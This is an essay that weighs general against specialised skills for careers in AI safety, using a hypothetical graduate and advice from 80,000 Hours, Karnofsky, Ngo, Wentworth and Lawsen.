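# General or specialised skills for AI safety careers when priorities may change

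## The choice between general and specialised skills

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced AI usually need some years of training before they can contribute much. They have to choose that training while people in the field still disagree about which work matters, and priorities may have changed by the time they finish. Some advisers recommend skills that would stay useful under many different priorities. Others recommend specialising early in one urgent problem, because later work on it may come too late. Some people think the choice should be considered for the field as a whole, which can spread specialists across many problems even if each of them works on only one.

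A hypothetical computer science graduate has two job offers, each for two years. The first is from a small team working on interpretability, which means studying why an AI system behaves as it does and explaining it in terms people can understand. She would learn the team's methods, its software and the research behind them. The second is from the technology policy unit of a government department, where she would write advice for ministers, learn how a department wins a budget and, by the second year, manage two or three people. She wants the job that will lead to the larger reduction in risk over her career. She doesn't know whether interpretability will still look as promising in two years, or whether this government will have much say over AI by then.

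Both offers are for AI safety jobs, which aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most jobs of this kind are in technical research, engineering, policy or operations (the hiring, budgeting and administration that keep an organisation running). 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, also lists security, advocacy and building the field. Its *AI safety technical research* separates empirical work (experiments on current systems) from theoretical work (mathematical reasoning about future ones). It also separates research leads, who choose the projects, from contributors, who carry them out. In empirical teams, contributors are often software engineers.

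A research agenda is a programme of technical work based on one idea of how to make AI safe. One example is interpretability. Another is control, which is work to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if the systems themselves are unsafe. Researchers disagree strongly about which agendas will work, and 80,000 Hours advises people in the field to be unsure about their own.

### What two years of work leaves behind

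Either job would give the graduate career capital, meaning the skills, connections, reputation, credentials and savings that let a person do more later. *Our new series on building skills* (80,000 Hours, 2024) lists character instead of reputation, and recommends "build useful skills" as a rule of thumb for acquiring the rest. *Career capital* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) names skills, connections and credentials. Both list skills first, and the disagreement over general and specialised training is mostly about skills.

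A general skill, such as management, policy work or clear writing, is one that a person can use under many different priorities. A specialised skill's value depends on one research agenda, problem or institution staying important. 80,000 Hours' older guide *Career capital* makes nearly the same distinction between "transferable" and "specialist" career capital. It says that specialising raises the risk that a change in the situation makes the skills less useful, but that the highest-impact jobs often require it. It judges the rewards often high enough to justify the risk, especially for people who keep some backup options. For people who are early in their careers, or very unsure which path suits them, it suggests that it can be better to build transferable skills first and specialise later. The graduate is both, so on this advice she leans slightly towards the policy job.

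"General" describes where a skill is useful, not how much of it a person has. A civil servant who has spent fifteen years getting bills through a legislature has a skill as deep as a researcher's, and can use it to work on AI, pandemics or pensions. 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* includes several examples of such people. Suzy Duester, who had planned to become a public defender, used a legal background to enter government, worked on criminal justice reform in the Executive Office of the President of the United States, and could move from there into other areas of policy. Alexander Hamilton wanted a battlefield command in the American Revolution and instead wrote George Washington's letters to Congress. 80,000 Hours chose these cases to illustrate a point, so they aren't evidence of how often such careers succeed, but they do show that a skill can be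 both general and hard to acquire. It is also common for a skill to be specialised but shallow, like that of someone who has read about a single agenda for three months.

A specialised field can also lack general skills. 80,000 Hours attributes the difficulty of getting a job in technical safety research to a shortage of managers. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so technical organisations hire people who need little supervision. If that is right, the graduate is lucky to have the interpretability offer, and a good manager with enough technical knowledge could help the team that made it a great deal.

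Few skills are wholly general or wholly specialised. Machine learning engineering is useful for almost every empirical research agenda, but less useful in government. A policy job builds both kinds of skill. Judgement about which proposals a minister can get through would carry over to other causes, while knowledge of one department's procedures loses most of its value if decisions about AI end up being made elsewhere. How well a skill keeps its value therefore depends on how priorities change. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses the word "aptitude" for a type of work that people can get good at in many jobs and apply to many causes. On the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky marked government jobs, political jobs and non-technical roles at AI companies as suitable for generalists, but warned that government work probably takes a long time to have an effect. Karnofsky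 also expected the list of high-value jobs to change a lot from year to year.

The graduate's decision also depends on three other quantities. 80,000 Hours defines career leverage as roughly the value of the resources a person can put towards a chosen solution, including money, other people's work and their own. An official who makes spending from a $200 million budget 2 per cent more effective adds $4 million of value. Institutions also have leverage, meaning how much a given amount of work there can change what happens with AI. A policy unit has a lot of leverage if AI companies must follow the department's rules, and very little if the department only publishes reports.

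Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most human work, including AI research. If the graduate expects that in three years, a two-year apprenticeship takes up most of the time in which her work could matter, but only a small part of it if she expects that in twenty. People also lose time and output when they move from one priority to another. An interpretability researcher who moves into policy after two years starts again near the bottom, without contacts, and may take a year to become as useful as before.

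### Crucial considerations

Priorities can change slightly, as when an agenda turns out somewhat less promising than people had hoped, and a person can usually respond by adjusting what she does. They can also change completely. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or fact that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than just refine it. He describes a hiker with a map and compass who is working out an exact bearing, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could have been pointing anywhere, so the careful work on the bearing is worthless.

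Bostrom also gave a more exact definition of a crucial consideration for people who want to do the most good by some fixed standard. They can't calculate every consequence, so they adopt a subgoal, such as more funding for some line of research, as a stand-in for the final aim. A crucial consideration "radically changes the expected value" of reaching the subgoal, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. A series of crucial considerations can alternately favour and oppose the same subgoal, and Bostrom called such a series a deliberation ladder.

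The talk's longest example relevant to technology policy concerns funding for nanotechnology. The technology could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, which favours funding it, but it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, which counts against funding. However, somebody will develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first, which favours funding again. Against that, the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare. Yet nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early runs for longer, so an early start might leave more time to prepare. Superintelligent AI could remove the danger from nanotechnology if it came first, while nanotechnology would do nothing about the danger from AI. That is a reason to oppose the funding. But open opposition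 would antagonise the scientists whose cooperation one needs, which is a reason to work alongside them and push for safeguards. Bostrom saw no reason to think that these were the last relevant considerations.

Someone whose only expertise was making the case for nanotechnology funding would have been on the wrong side at every other step, while someone who understood research budgets and had the scientists' trust could have contributed at all of them. This is the most favourable case for general skills, and it comes from a thought experiment in which nobody had to live through the reversals or suffer their consequences.

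Such flips are at least conceivable in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers sometimes disagree because one thinks another's strategy increases the risk of catastrophe. If the graduate came to believe that about her own team's work, she would have to stop doing it, and no adjustment within the job would help. Bostrom thought that people trying to improve the very long-run future should expect more of these surprises than people pursuing an ordinary good life. Billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results, but hardly anyone has had comparable feedback on how to steer a civilisation through a new technology.

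Bostrom had no clear answer to what one should do when more crucial considerations may lie ahead, but he suggested trying a little of several things. He advised against hasty action, especially if it is irreversible, and recommended more analysis to find the missing considerations sooner. He also suggested treating a new argument's effect on expected value as smaller than it first appears, since another argument may soon follow, and giving weight to several moral theories at once, as if each had delegates in a parliament. While the larger questions remain unsettled, he suggested giving somewhat more weight to near-term aims, including one's own interests. He also favoured building civilisation's capacity to think wisely about such questions over pursuing very specific goals.

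Part of this supports general skills, because the warning about irrevocable action applies directly to a career that would be hard to leave. But the advice to discount new arguments supports specialising, because a specialist who follows it won't abandon an agenda every time somebody publishes a clever objection. Looking for crucial considerations is also a specialised job. The slides for Bostrom's talk describe the capacity he had in mind as "not more powers but rather propensity to use powers better". This is different from career capital, because a graduate can gain a great deal of skill and influence without getting any better at deciding what to use them for.

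### Hedges and options

General skills have two different benefits, which people often conflate when they defend these skills as the safe choice. Only one of the benefits should matter to someone who cares solely about the expected amount of good.

Suppose one of two agendas will prove useful and the other useless, with even odds, and a person fully trained in the useful one does 10 units of good. Training in one agenda now yields either 10 or 0, an average of 5. If half the training is worth half as much, splitting it evenly between the two yields 5 in either case. This is a hedge, which narrows the spread between good and bad outcomes but here leaves the average unchanged. Now suppose the person spends the first year on skills that both agendas need, learns which agenda works and then trains in it, doing 8 units of good rather than 10 because of the late start. This is an option, and it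 raises the average to 8 because the person chooses with better information.

A person who cares only about expected good has no reason to give up any of it for the hedge. If splitting her training lowered the certain result from 5 to 4.5, she should not split it. She might reasonably want a hedge for her own sake, for instance to protect her income, but that is a different aim. The option is worth giving something up for even if she is indifferent to risk, because it has option value, which is the gain in expected value from being able to choose later, once she knows more.

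Environmental economists call this "quasi-option value", a concept that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, introduced in 1974. They usually use plain "option value" for a premium that depends on people disliking risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner can either preserve or permanently convert to farmland. Nobody yet knows whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material. In the chapter's made-up figures, committing to preserve the forest for ever brings 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and deciding later also brings 320 if it proves valuable, but 140 if it doesn't, because the owner can then farm it. The whole gain from waiting comes from the case in which new information changes the owner's decision.

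An owner who waits can still preserve the land for ever, so waiting is never worse than promising to do so now. Whether waiting is better than farming immediately depends on the figures. Similarly, keeping general skills and the option to specialise later is at least as good as resolving never to specialise, but it may be better or worse than specialising today.

For an option to have value, three conditions must hold:

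- There is real uncertainty about which choice is best. If the person in the two-agenda example already knew which agenda worked, she would do 10 units of good by starting at once and only 8 by waiting.
- News arrives in time to act on. If the year of waiting taught her nothing, she would have to guess anyway, and her average would fall to 4, below the 5 she could have had at the outset.
- The commitment is costly to undo. If she could change agendas for free, she could train in either one immediately, move when the news came and lose nothing by having started.

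The graduate clearly meets the first condition. The second depends on her timelines and on whether two years of research would settle anything about interpretability. The third is weaker than it may look if she starts in technical work, because 80,000 Hours points out that people who do so may be able to move into governance, where few have their training or their experience of the industry. Moving from governance to technical work could well be harder, since her mathematics would have gone rusty after two years. Unlike the forest owner, she loses some options whichever offer she accepts.

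Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter notes that waiting to act on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming continue. Safety research left undone this year is a similar loss if the systems it was meant for arrive before anyone makes it up. The chapter also reports a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's worth right. Such evidence is thin, and results about forests may not apply to careers. Still, the graduate could easily gain less from keeping her options open than she would lose by misjudging how much good an interpretability researcher or a policy adviser does in a year.

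## The case for building general skills first

How much good the graduate does in a year of either job will depend heavily on how good she turns out to be at it. Holden Karnofsky started from this point in his 2021 career advice for longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. AI was one of the main causes he had in mind.

### Aptitudes instead of destinations

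People who want to do good with their careers often start by picking a cause, or a job they hope to have in ten or twenty years, and then work backwards. Karnofsky thought this could be useful but was a poor guide for people just starting out. Whether a job in the right cause comes up when they need one is largely luck, and he thought most people's best guess about where they'll be in ten years is wrong. He suggested choosing an aptitude first, and listed nine: running and supporting organisations, rising through government or a similar institution, research on the big questions about what to prioritise, communicating with a particular audience, founding organisations, building communities, software engineering (whose value may have changed now that AI systems can write code), information security and academia. He admitted that for the last two, an aptitude hardly differs from a career path.

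Karnofsky explained the idea with two imaginary project managers. One hopes to learn the skills for a project management job at an organisation in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. The other only wants to find out whether she is good at managing projects and, if so, to get better. Twenty years later those organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company needs a good manager for a job that nobody had thought of. The first manager's plan has failed. The second has spent her time working out whether she is good at project management or should try another aptitude, which Karnofsky considered the right question.

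She can also answer that question fairly early, whereas a good first year of a twenty-year plan reveals very little about year fifteen. Karnofsky would judge someone who helps to run organisations by her raises, her promotions and whether her closest colleagues would give her a glowing reference. In government, colleagues could tell her after about a year whether she was moving up at a good rate. A communicator should have a good idea within two or three years. He thought independent research on big questions was one of the hardest aptitudes, but guessed that an excellent researcher could show her ability in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week.

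These are mostly signs that an employer is pleased, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Karnofsky accepted them as a first approximation. He expected that someone rising quickly in an institution could probably move to a relevant part of it at some point.

### How much ability matters

Karnofsky claimed that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them". Someone outstanding at any of the nine aptitudes probably has an enormous expected impact, much more than someone barely holding on to a job near the top of everybody's list. His rule of thumb was therefore to choose the aptitude for which the fewest people are more in demand than you are. He added that people who excel get to know others who excel, and can influence them. For instance, AI companies want impressive people on their boards, many of whom made their names in other fields.

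Suppose, with invented numbers, that interpretability work does twice as much good as policy work by an equally able person, and that people in the top tenth of either field do five times as much good as the typical person in it. If the graduate would be in the top tenth in policy but typical in interpretability, she would do two and a half times as much good in policy. But if she has no idea where she would excel, her ability gives her no reason to prefer either field, and she should choose interpretability because the work does twice as much good. The argument therefore holds only if she knows something about her own abilities or can find out without much time or effort.

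Karnofsky similarly asked whether the differences people can predict between causes outweigh the differences in how good they would be at the work. He answered that they usually don't, or at least that the two are comparable. He offered no data for this, and said that any ranking of the aptitudes by impact would be a wild guess. His answer does fit the uncertainty about priorities, because a large difference between two causes doesn't help someone choose between them if they don't know what it is.

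Many people who build an aptitude will never get a job in their preferred cause. Karnofsky thought they could still matter a great deal if they were ready to switch when an opportunity came up. He estimated that someone who is succeeding, has developed abilities few can match and is prepared to move will often have a higher expected impact than someone in a seemingly top-priority job who isn't performing "excellently, sustainably or flexibly". Staying ready is hard. The move could mean a large pay cut, a new city and a loss of status, so he thought people needed savings, deliberate mental preparation and enough contact with the community that they wouldn't arrive as strangers.

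Karnofsky compared an exceptional person who is ready to move with a struggling one who isn't, so his comparison gives no reason to think a successful specialist should have trained more generally.

He also called specialisation powerful, and did not advocate learning a bit of everything. Some people have two aptitudes that are more valuable together than either is alone, like a good software engineer who can also manage engineers. He thought the best way to get there was to start with one and add another when a chance came up, and he generally wouldn't recommend pursuing several at once early in a career. Following this advice, the graduate would treat the policy unit as a place to become very good at government, rather than a way to postpone the choice. He also asked readers not to make a radically different decision just because they thought he would favour it.

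### Jobs that a community misses

Two years earlier Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, had reached a similar conclusion by looking at how the effective altruism community gives advice. He argued that most of its members should spend the first few years of their careers, and perhaps longer, building career capital, usually outside the movement's own organisations. The community had first told people that it was short of money, so many took well-paid jobs to donate. Then it said it was short of talent, and recent graduates became disillusioned when they failed to get jobs at its organisations. By 2019 it was saying that it lacked particular skills.

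Ngo thought the community had "overfit", with people tailoring their careers too closely to the jobs it considered important at the time. His main example was politics, which was a recommended path by 2019 but hadn't been a few years before, and he asked "what else have we been overlooking?" He argued that if the community had given more weight to ordinary career advice five years earlier, it would have had more people in politics, more people with general career capital and fewer graduates who had aimed their whole job search at a handful of organisations. He acknowledged that this would have had costs too, and had no strong opinion on whether they would have outweighed the benefits.

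He thought part of the problem was social. The people who handed out money and advice worked at these organisations, so a job there carried status, and each organisation had reason to encourage as many applicants as possible. A modest preference for some jobs could turn into a belief that nothing else counted. When everyone in a community follows the same advice, the community also has fewer ways to find out that the advice is wrong. Ngo imagined a country ripe for a political campaign, where everyone who might have run the campaign had already left politics for something the community rated more highly.

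Politics is only one example, and Ngo chose it with hindsight. He didn't count the people who built general skills in fields that never became useful, as a fair test would. But the community overlooked a field as large as politics for several years, which is some evidence that its list of top jobs was a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

Ngo flagged five assumptions that he hadn't fully justified. Two concern the health of the community: that people should feel comfortable taking risks, and that a sharp line between "committed" and "uncommitted" members does harm. The other three matter more to the graduate:

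- People often gain influence through their career capital as a whole, and not mainly through their skills.
- People can learn the most important skills in a range of jobs, and those skills transfer fairly well.
- Work in the first few years of a career is generally much less valuable than later work.

The last of these is the most important. Ngo guessed that it takes between six months and two years for a new graduate's work to be worth more than the money and supervision her employer spends on her, though he called this guess very uninformed. He also thought it plausible, again with a lot of uncertainty, that someone who had spent a few years elsewhere would often be more than ten times as valuable in these jobs as the same person straight out of university. If so, two years of early work are worth about as much as ten weeks of later work, and almost any useful training is worth giving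 that up. By then, 80,000 Hours had come to favour narrower career capital, because in its experience this more often took people further. The disagreement was smaller than it sounds, since Ngo agreed that a job at a top think tank would be an excellent start.

### The pressure to start at once

All of this assumes there will be time for the later work. In 2023 Alex Lawsen, who had managed the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, argued that it was a common mistake to feel compelled to work on AI immediately because transformative systems might arrive soon. He considered it a mistake mainly because people treat a timeline as a date rather than a spread of probabilities over many years.

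The year in which AI is most likely to arrive needn't be the year in which the graduate can expect to help most. Someone who talks of "ten-year timelines" usually means a 50 per cent chance that AI arrives within ten years. In Lawsen's illustration, 15 per cent of the probability falls in the next three years, 35 per cent in the seven after that, 25 per cent in the following seven and the last 25 per cent over the next century. Suppose the graduate needs five years of training before she is much use. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, there is about a 25 per cent chance that she finishes training too late. But she would have achieved little in those cases anyway, so she gives up little by training for the other 75 per cent.

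Lawsen also thought that most of the useful technical work would happen shortly before AI reached this level, when researchers could see what kind of system they were dealing with. On that view, someone who expected ten years could reasonably spend seven or eight of them preparing. Experience might become more valuable as the field grew, because a senior researcher or manager could direct the work of many newcomers.

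He agreed that someone who was sure AI would arrive within a few years, and that nothing done afterwards would matter, shouldn't plan a fifteen-year career. For someone less certain, whether long training makes sense depends on how likely they think each arrival date is. If they put half the probability within the next three years, five years of training would come too late more often than not.

His other exception applies to the graduate. The best preparation for a job is often the job itself, so someone who gets an offer from a good safety team to do the work she most wants to do long term should probably take it. Lawsen was more worried about people who have no such offer and do something badly suited to them because it feels urgent, such as a promising researcher who organises community events and hates it, or a new graduate who turns down a good engineering internship to do research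 alone with little feedback. His warning is a strong argument for general skills for people in that position, but a much weaker reason for the graduate to turn down the interpretability team.

### Fields with no settled method

Karnofsky and Ngo were thinking largely of skills such as management. John Wentworth's *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (johnswentworth, 2021) made a case for general skills within technical work. He separated problems that people basically understand, such as building bridges, from problems they basically don't, such as fusion power, cancer and artificial neural networks. With enough money and specialists, known methods will reliably produce a bridge. They haven't produced a fusion power plant, and if they could, fusion would count as a problem that people understand. Solving problems of the second kind will therefore take more than knowledge of existing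 methods. Wentworth thought it would take skill in experimenting, building models and noticing patterns and bottlenecks.

He gave an example from a card game called Proset, in which each card has dots of various colours. The player has to find a set of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. A red-and-blue card, a blue-and-green card and a red-and-green card would do, since each colour appears twice. To solve the game by computer, make a table *A* with a column for each card and a row for each colour, and write 1 where the card has the colour and 0 where it doesn't. The player then needs columns that add up to an even number in every row, which means finding a non-zero *x* with *Ax* = 0 in arithmetic modulo 2. A standard procedure from a first course in linear algebra does this. The difficult step is noticing that the card game is a linear algebra problem, and most coursework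 gives students little practice at that.

For practice, Wentworth recommended keeping ten or twenty unsolved problems in mind, trying every new technique on them and prioritising techniques that help with several. He thought probability, programming, optimisation and linear algebra carried over well. He thought abstract algebra and topology, despite their reputation for generality, seldom reveal anything a person wouldn't have noticed another way.

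One reader pointed out that Wentworth hadn't explained how much of each subject to learn, even though studying one in more depth leaves less time for others. Wentworth replied that it is safe to put off most of a subject until it is needed, provided one knows enough to recognise when it applies. Another reader observed that experiments on many of the problems on Wentworth's list are very expensive or raise ethical difficulties. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a versatile thinker without access to a reactor can't learn much about plasmas. The failure of existing methods also doesn't show that a generalist will do better than a specialist, since someone who has studied plasmas for years knows which approaches have failed and why, and can learn linear algebra too. Wentworth based his support for the approach mostly on his own experience.

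If Wentworth is right, though, the graduate could build general skills in either job. An interpretability team that lets her work on several kinds of problem and learn the mathematics behind its tools might give her more of the skills he had in mind than a policy unit would.

### Carrying on as normal

Six months after reading Karnofsky's advice, one reader wrote that it had probably made their plans worse. They had concluded that they could carry on much as before, paying slightly more attention to a few aptitudes. The reader thought that if many people did that, nobody would work out how to make AI safe, and that it would be better to identify which skills might make the future go well and learn those. They accepted that cautious advice might suit a large audience, because a community full of people whose long shots had failed wouldn't be much use in an emergency. But they thought exceptional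 people should aim at the goal more directly. They also argued that people should be suspicious if they take career advice seriously and end up with the plan they already had.

Karnofsky asked for much more than this. He wanted people to become excellent, check whether they were on track and stay ready for a move that required sacrifices, and he chose aptitudes that seemed likely to help with long-term goals. The reader also conceded that they were probably neglecting career capital by taking a more direct path. Still, the objection is partly right. Karnofsky told people early in their careers that performing well mattered more than working for an organisation whose mission excited them, and that they should usually trust their instincts about what to try next. Someone could follow both pieces of advice for ten years without asking how their skill would reduce a risk.

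Lawsen's partial remedy was for people to have a plausible story about how their current work might help, including a result they could measure. He suggested completing the sentence "I'll know I'm doing this well because". He also recommended choosing a job for a fixed period, such as two years, and then properly considering the alternatives. In the policy unit, the graduate might complete the sentence with "a minister has adopted a rule on AI that I drafted", which she would be unlikely to achieve by carrying on as normal.

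Another commenter doubted that long preparation would help in an emergency at all. The commenter argued that some of the most successful early cryptocurrency traders and some of the best amateur forecasters in the Covid-19 pandemic had relied on short bursts of very intense work, and that much of the important work in AI safety seemed to come from fairly junior people. The commenter noted that mRNA vaccines were an exception. Karnofsky agreed that people can rise quickly in new and neglected areas. But he expected the best opportunities in a crisis over AI to go to people who were already senior in AI companies or government, could run large projects or had spent years working with large AI models. He didn't think they would be open to generalists whose main asset was a willingness to drop everything. His standard for a useful general skill was evidently very high, and years of work with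 large models would count as specialised training on most definitions.

### What Karnofsky and Ngo have done since

Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. That July, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects that he wanted people to take on. He said that for years work on AI risk had largely meant theorising or trying to persuade others, and it was hard to know whether any of it had helped, but that much of it now consisted of well-defined tasks with a manager and a measurable result. For example, researchers could tell a model during training that exploiting loopholes in a task was acceptable, tell it the opposite in normal use, and measure whether it cheated less. To the extent that he is right, Wentworth's argument applies to less of AI safety than it did in 2021.

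Karnofsky's emphasis changed as well. In 2021 he thought that advancing on almost any government career track was a good start. In 2025 he warned people not to assume they should be "climbing random ladders in the government", and called it "insane" for someone interested in AI safety not even to have looked for a job in it. But he still told people to choose by personal fit among options that all looked competitive, because impact estimates soon become too noisy to help much. He also still thought that doing almost anything well brings unexpected benefits, and gave the example of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, whose success he believed had ended up helping AI safety. He thought the field could now use almost any skill, including legal and operational ones. On this view, the graduate can build a general skill in an AI safety job and has less reason to build it elsewhere first.

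Karnofsky's wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company and is a reason for some caution about his enthusiasm for jobs at AI companies. The older advice was also still in circulation in April 2025, when 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*, a compilation of career advice from past guests, opened with him on "just kicking ass at whatever".

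Ngo later worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. According to the podcast episode Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, he then resigned, became an independent researcher and philosopher, and published a collection of short stories about AI in December 2025. In a recent comment, Ngo described Anthropic as the implicit cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism, and thought it very plausible that the rest of the movement would mainly become its recruiting pipeline. He considered this mostly bad, and another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. His concern closely resembles the one he raised in 2019, which was about nonprofits rather than a company.

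Employers are still looking for generalists. Ben West wrote in June 2026 that he wanted to hire some, in response to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026). He was sceptical of the common advice to write publicly to get noticed, and thought applicants should instead show they had succeeded at the kind of work they were applying to do. For a manager, that probably means having managed people, which she could have done in almost any field.

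## The case for specialising now

80,000 Hours first recommended general career capital, and changed its mind partly because of how readers acted on the advice. Its page *Why and how to keep your options open*, from about 2014, gave the original reasoning. People learn more about careers and about themselves as they go, and some jobs that seem permanent, such as travel agent, stop being in demand. People who want to do good have another reason to stay flexible, because new problems appear and researchers get better at telling which ones are most pressing. The charity thought that keeping options open often mattered more than having an immediate impact, especially early in a career. It suggested starting in a high-status corporate job, because it thought moving from consulting into the social sector was easier than the reverse.

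It supported this with some arithmetic. Someone who does one unit of good every five years does 8 units in forty years. If she can switch after five years to an option twice as good, she does 1 + (7 × 2) = 15. If she can double her impact every five years, she does 255. The doubling was based on a poll of researchers, who expected GiveWell's top charity to be 50 to 300 per cent more effective in two years. But a donor can switch to a better charity in minutes, while a person who changes career often has to start again as a beginner. The calculation also leaves out what people gain by staying where they are. A specialist who becomes twice as good at her work after five years also does 15 units.

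By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours counted this advice among its mistakes. Readers had gone into consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups to build career capital, but the charity's *Annual review December 2017* (2017) said these were rarely the best early options for people focused on its top problems. The charity admitted to "too much emphasis on flexibility" and to having put consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of its career ranking. It now thought most people should go straight into one of its priority paths, such as AI safety research, or perhaps to graduate school. This still involved years of training. The charity estimated that only 40 per cent of the people who had made the biggest changes of plan because of it that year had started to have an impact, since so many were going to graduate school first.

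The correction was slow to reach readers. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that the charity drafted two major articles on career capital in 2018 but published neither, and that it added a note to the old guide a year later than it should have. One reader who had noticed the contradiction argued that if the charity's views had changed this much in five to ten years, there was little hope of guessing which specialised skills would be scarce in another five to ten. Another replied that most of the changes were small, so someone who trained for government work on AI would still be close to the best option even if think tanks turned out to be slightly better. The first reader answered with a worse case, in which someone spends years preparing for operations jobs at effective altruism organisations and then finds far more applicants than jobs.

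I think the first reader was right that the charity's record should make people cautious about any specific forecast. But its reversal on consulting hurt generalists as well. Someone who had become a consultant on the charity's advice found a few years later that the charity valued that experience much less.

### Consulting compared with a non-profit job

80,000 Hours explained its change of mind most fully in a later post on management consulting. It guessed that someone with an offer from a top consulting firm had at least a 65 per cent chance of finding something better through a wider job search. To support this, it compared consulting with a job at a good non-profit working on one of its top problems. It chose non-profits because people often consider them the worst for career capital among its recommended first steps. If non-profits could match consulting, the other steps probably could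 too.

A consultant mostly meets other consultants and people in whichever industries her projects involve, even though consulting firms advertise their alumni networks. At a non-profit she would meet people who understand the problem and might work with her later. The subjects consultants learn about are similarly arbitrary. People the charity knew had learned about IT systems at Japanese banks, the law of mergers and acquisitions, and sewage companies.

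The charity rated consulting as good for skills, though not as good as people often think. It teaches communication and problem solving, and the big firms spend far more on training. But management consultants rarely manage anyone in their first few years, while junior staff at non-profits often manage volunteers or freelancers. Consultants also learn how to improve the systems of large organisations, whereas most of the employers the charity recommended had fewer than 50 staff and needed people who could set up and run basic systems.

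A job at McKinsey is an impressive credential, but anyone who can get one can probably prove their ability in other ways, such as through their academic record. The charity thought a year at a specialist research centre might impress AI policy employers more. Consulting's only clear advantage was savings, and people often saved less than they had hoped because their colleagues spent so much.

The charity thought its seven years of advising people supported this. Some of them had taken prestigious corporate jobs and then returned to work on important problems. In most cases, it saw no sign that they had more useful skills, or had reached senior positions sooner, than people who had worked on such problems throughout. Some of those who had stayed had raised millions of dollars for charity or founded new fields. Lewis Bollard, who spent a year at the consulting firm Bain and later joined Open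 Philanthropy, didn't believe he had gained many useful skills there. He said he had gone into consulting partly because he wasn't yet ready to work full time on animal advocacy.

This is an informal record with no control group, and the charity gave no numbers. The people who worked on important problems throughout may have been more able or more committed to begin with. The comparison also leaves out anyone who went into consulting and never came back, and anyone who joined a non-profit, did badly and lost touch. There is also reason to be wary of the charity's impressions from this period. In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the same grantmaker as Bollard, followed up some of 80,000 Hours' greatest successes and estimated that the charity had overstated its effect on people's careers by a factor of two, which it later acknowledged. The charity was suitably modest about consulting, claiming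 only that the people who took corporate jobs weren't clearly better off for it.

The case against consulting applies to general skills built in work that has little to do with any problem the graduate cares about, so it doesn't count against her policy offer. The charity listed government and think tank jobs among the better alternatives to consulting, partly because people in policy can change which problem they work on. In a technology unit, she would build a general skill somewhere that already matters for AI.

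### Three reasons for narrower career capital

The 2017 review gave three reasons to prefer career capital that is useful on only a few paths. Ngo answered each in 2019, in an exchange with one of the charity's advisers that followed his post *The career and the community*.

The charity first argued that for someone focused on its top problems, skills and contacts specific to those problems are usually more useful than general ones. Ngo thought this held unless a better specialised path appeared later, because ideas about priorities had shifted or seniority had brought new opportunities. The adviser suggested asking which job would leave someone further along a priority path in five to ten years. In the adviser's experience, the more specialised job usually did. But this test only works if the path is still a priority by then, which Ngo doubted, so it can't settle the disagreement.

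The second reason was that jobs with a high immediate impact often build good career capital as well. If so, people don't have to choose between helping now and preparing to help later. Ngo replied that immediate impact is fairly unimportant compared with what a person can do later in her career. I don't think this answers the point, because if two jobs are equally good preparation, the one that also does some good along the way is better, even if the good is small. Ngo's stronger reply, elsewhere in the exchange, was that very few jobs are good in so many ways and that new graduates find them hard to get. Most therefore face a harder choice between general and specialised work. The graduate is an exception, because an interpretability team has already offered her such a job.

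The charity's third reason was that help now is worth much more than help later, at least in some of its priority paths. Suppose each year of delay cuts the value of a year's work by 20 per cent (an invented figure). Work done five years from now is then worth about a third as much as the same work today, so a person would have to become three times as productive to make up for the delay. Ngo's guess of a tenfold gain from a few years elsewhere would easily be enough, although a person who starts at once also improves over those years. Ngo wasn't convinced that the value of help fell so quickly, but he called it a reasonable concern.

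The claim that help is worth more now than later was 80,000 Hours' weakest argument at the time. It relied on a survey that asked organisations how much they would discount later help. A year later, the charity admitted that it should have been more sceptical of the answers, partly because it had thought too little about how much time senior staff spend hiring and managing recruits. It didn't believe this changed its core advice. The argument is stronger now because it no longer depends on the survey. Anyone who expects AI to do most human work within a few years has a direct reason to think that help will soon be worth less.

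### The dispute over Jason Matheny

Both sides cited the career of Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, an American think tank for security and emerging technology. Ngo was excited about CSET largely because Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials, knew how American politics worked and were highly competent in general. He thought people would undervalue these advantages if they concentrated on filling a "skill gap". The charity's adviser agreed that networks and credentials matter as much as skills, but pointed out that Matheny's were in national security, intelligence, American policy and emerging technology. If Matheny had spent those years in management consulting or corporate law, the adviser argued, he would have had plenty of prestige but couldn't have founded CSET.

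Both sides cite Matheny's career, and both are describing his contacts in national security. Such contacts are useful for work on pandemics or nuclear weapons as well as AI, so they are general enough to stay useful if priorities change among those fields. They are also specialised enough to be much more useful for founding CSET than contacts in retail banking would be. His career would support early specialisation only if he had chosen national security because he already expected to work on AI policy. In any case, one career that both sides picked after it had succeeded is weak evidence.

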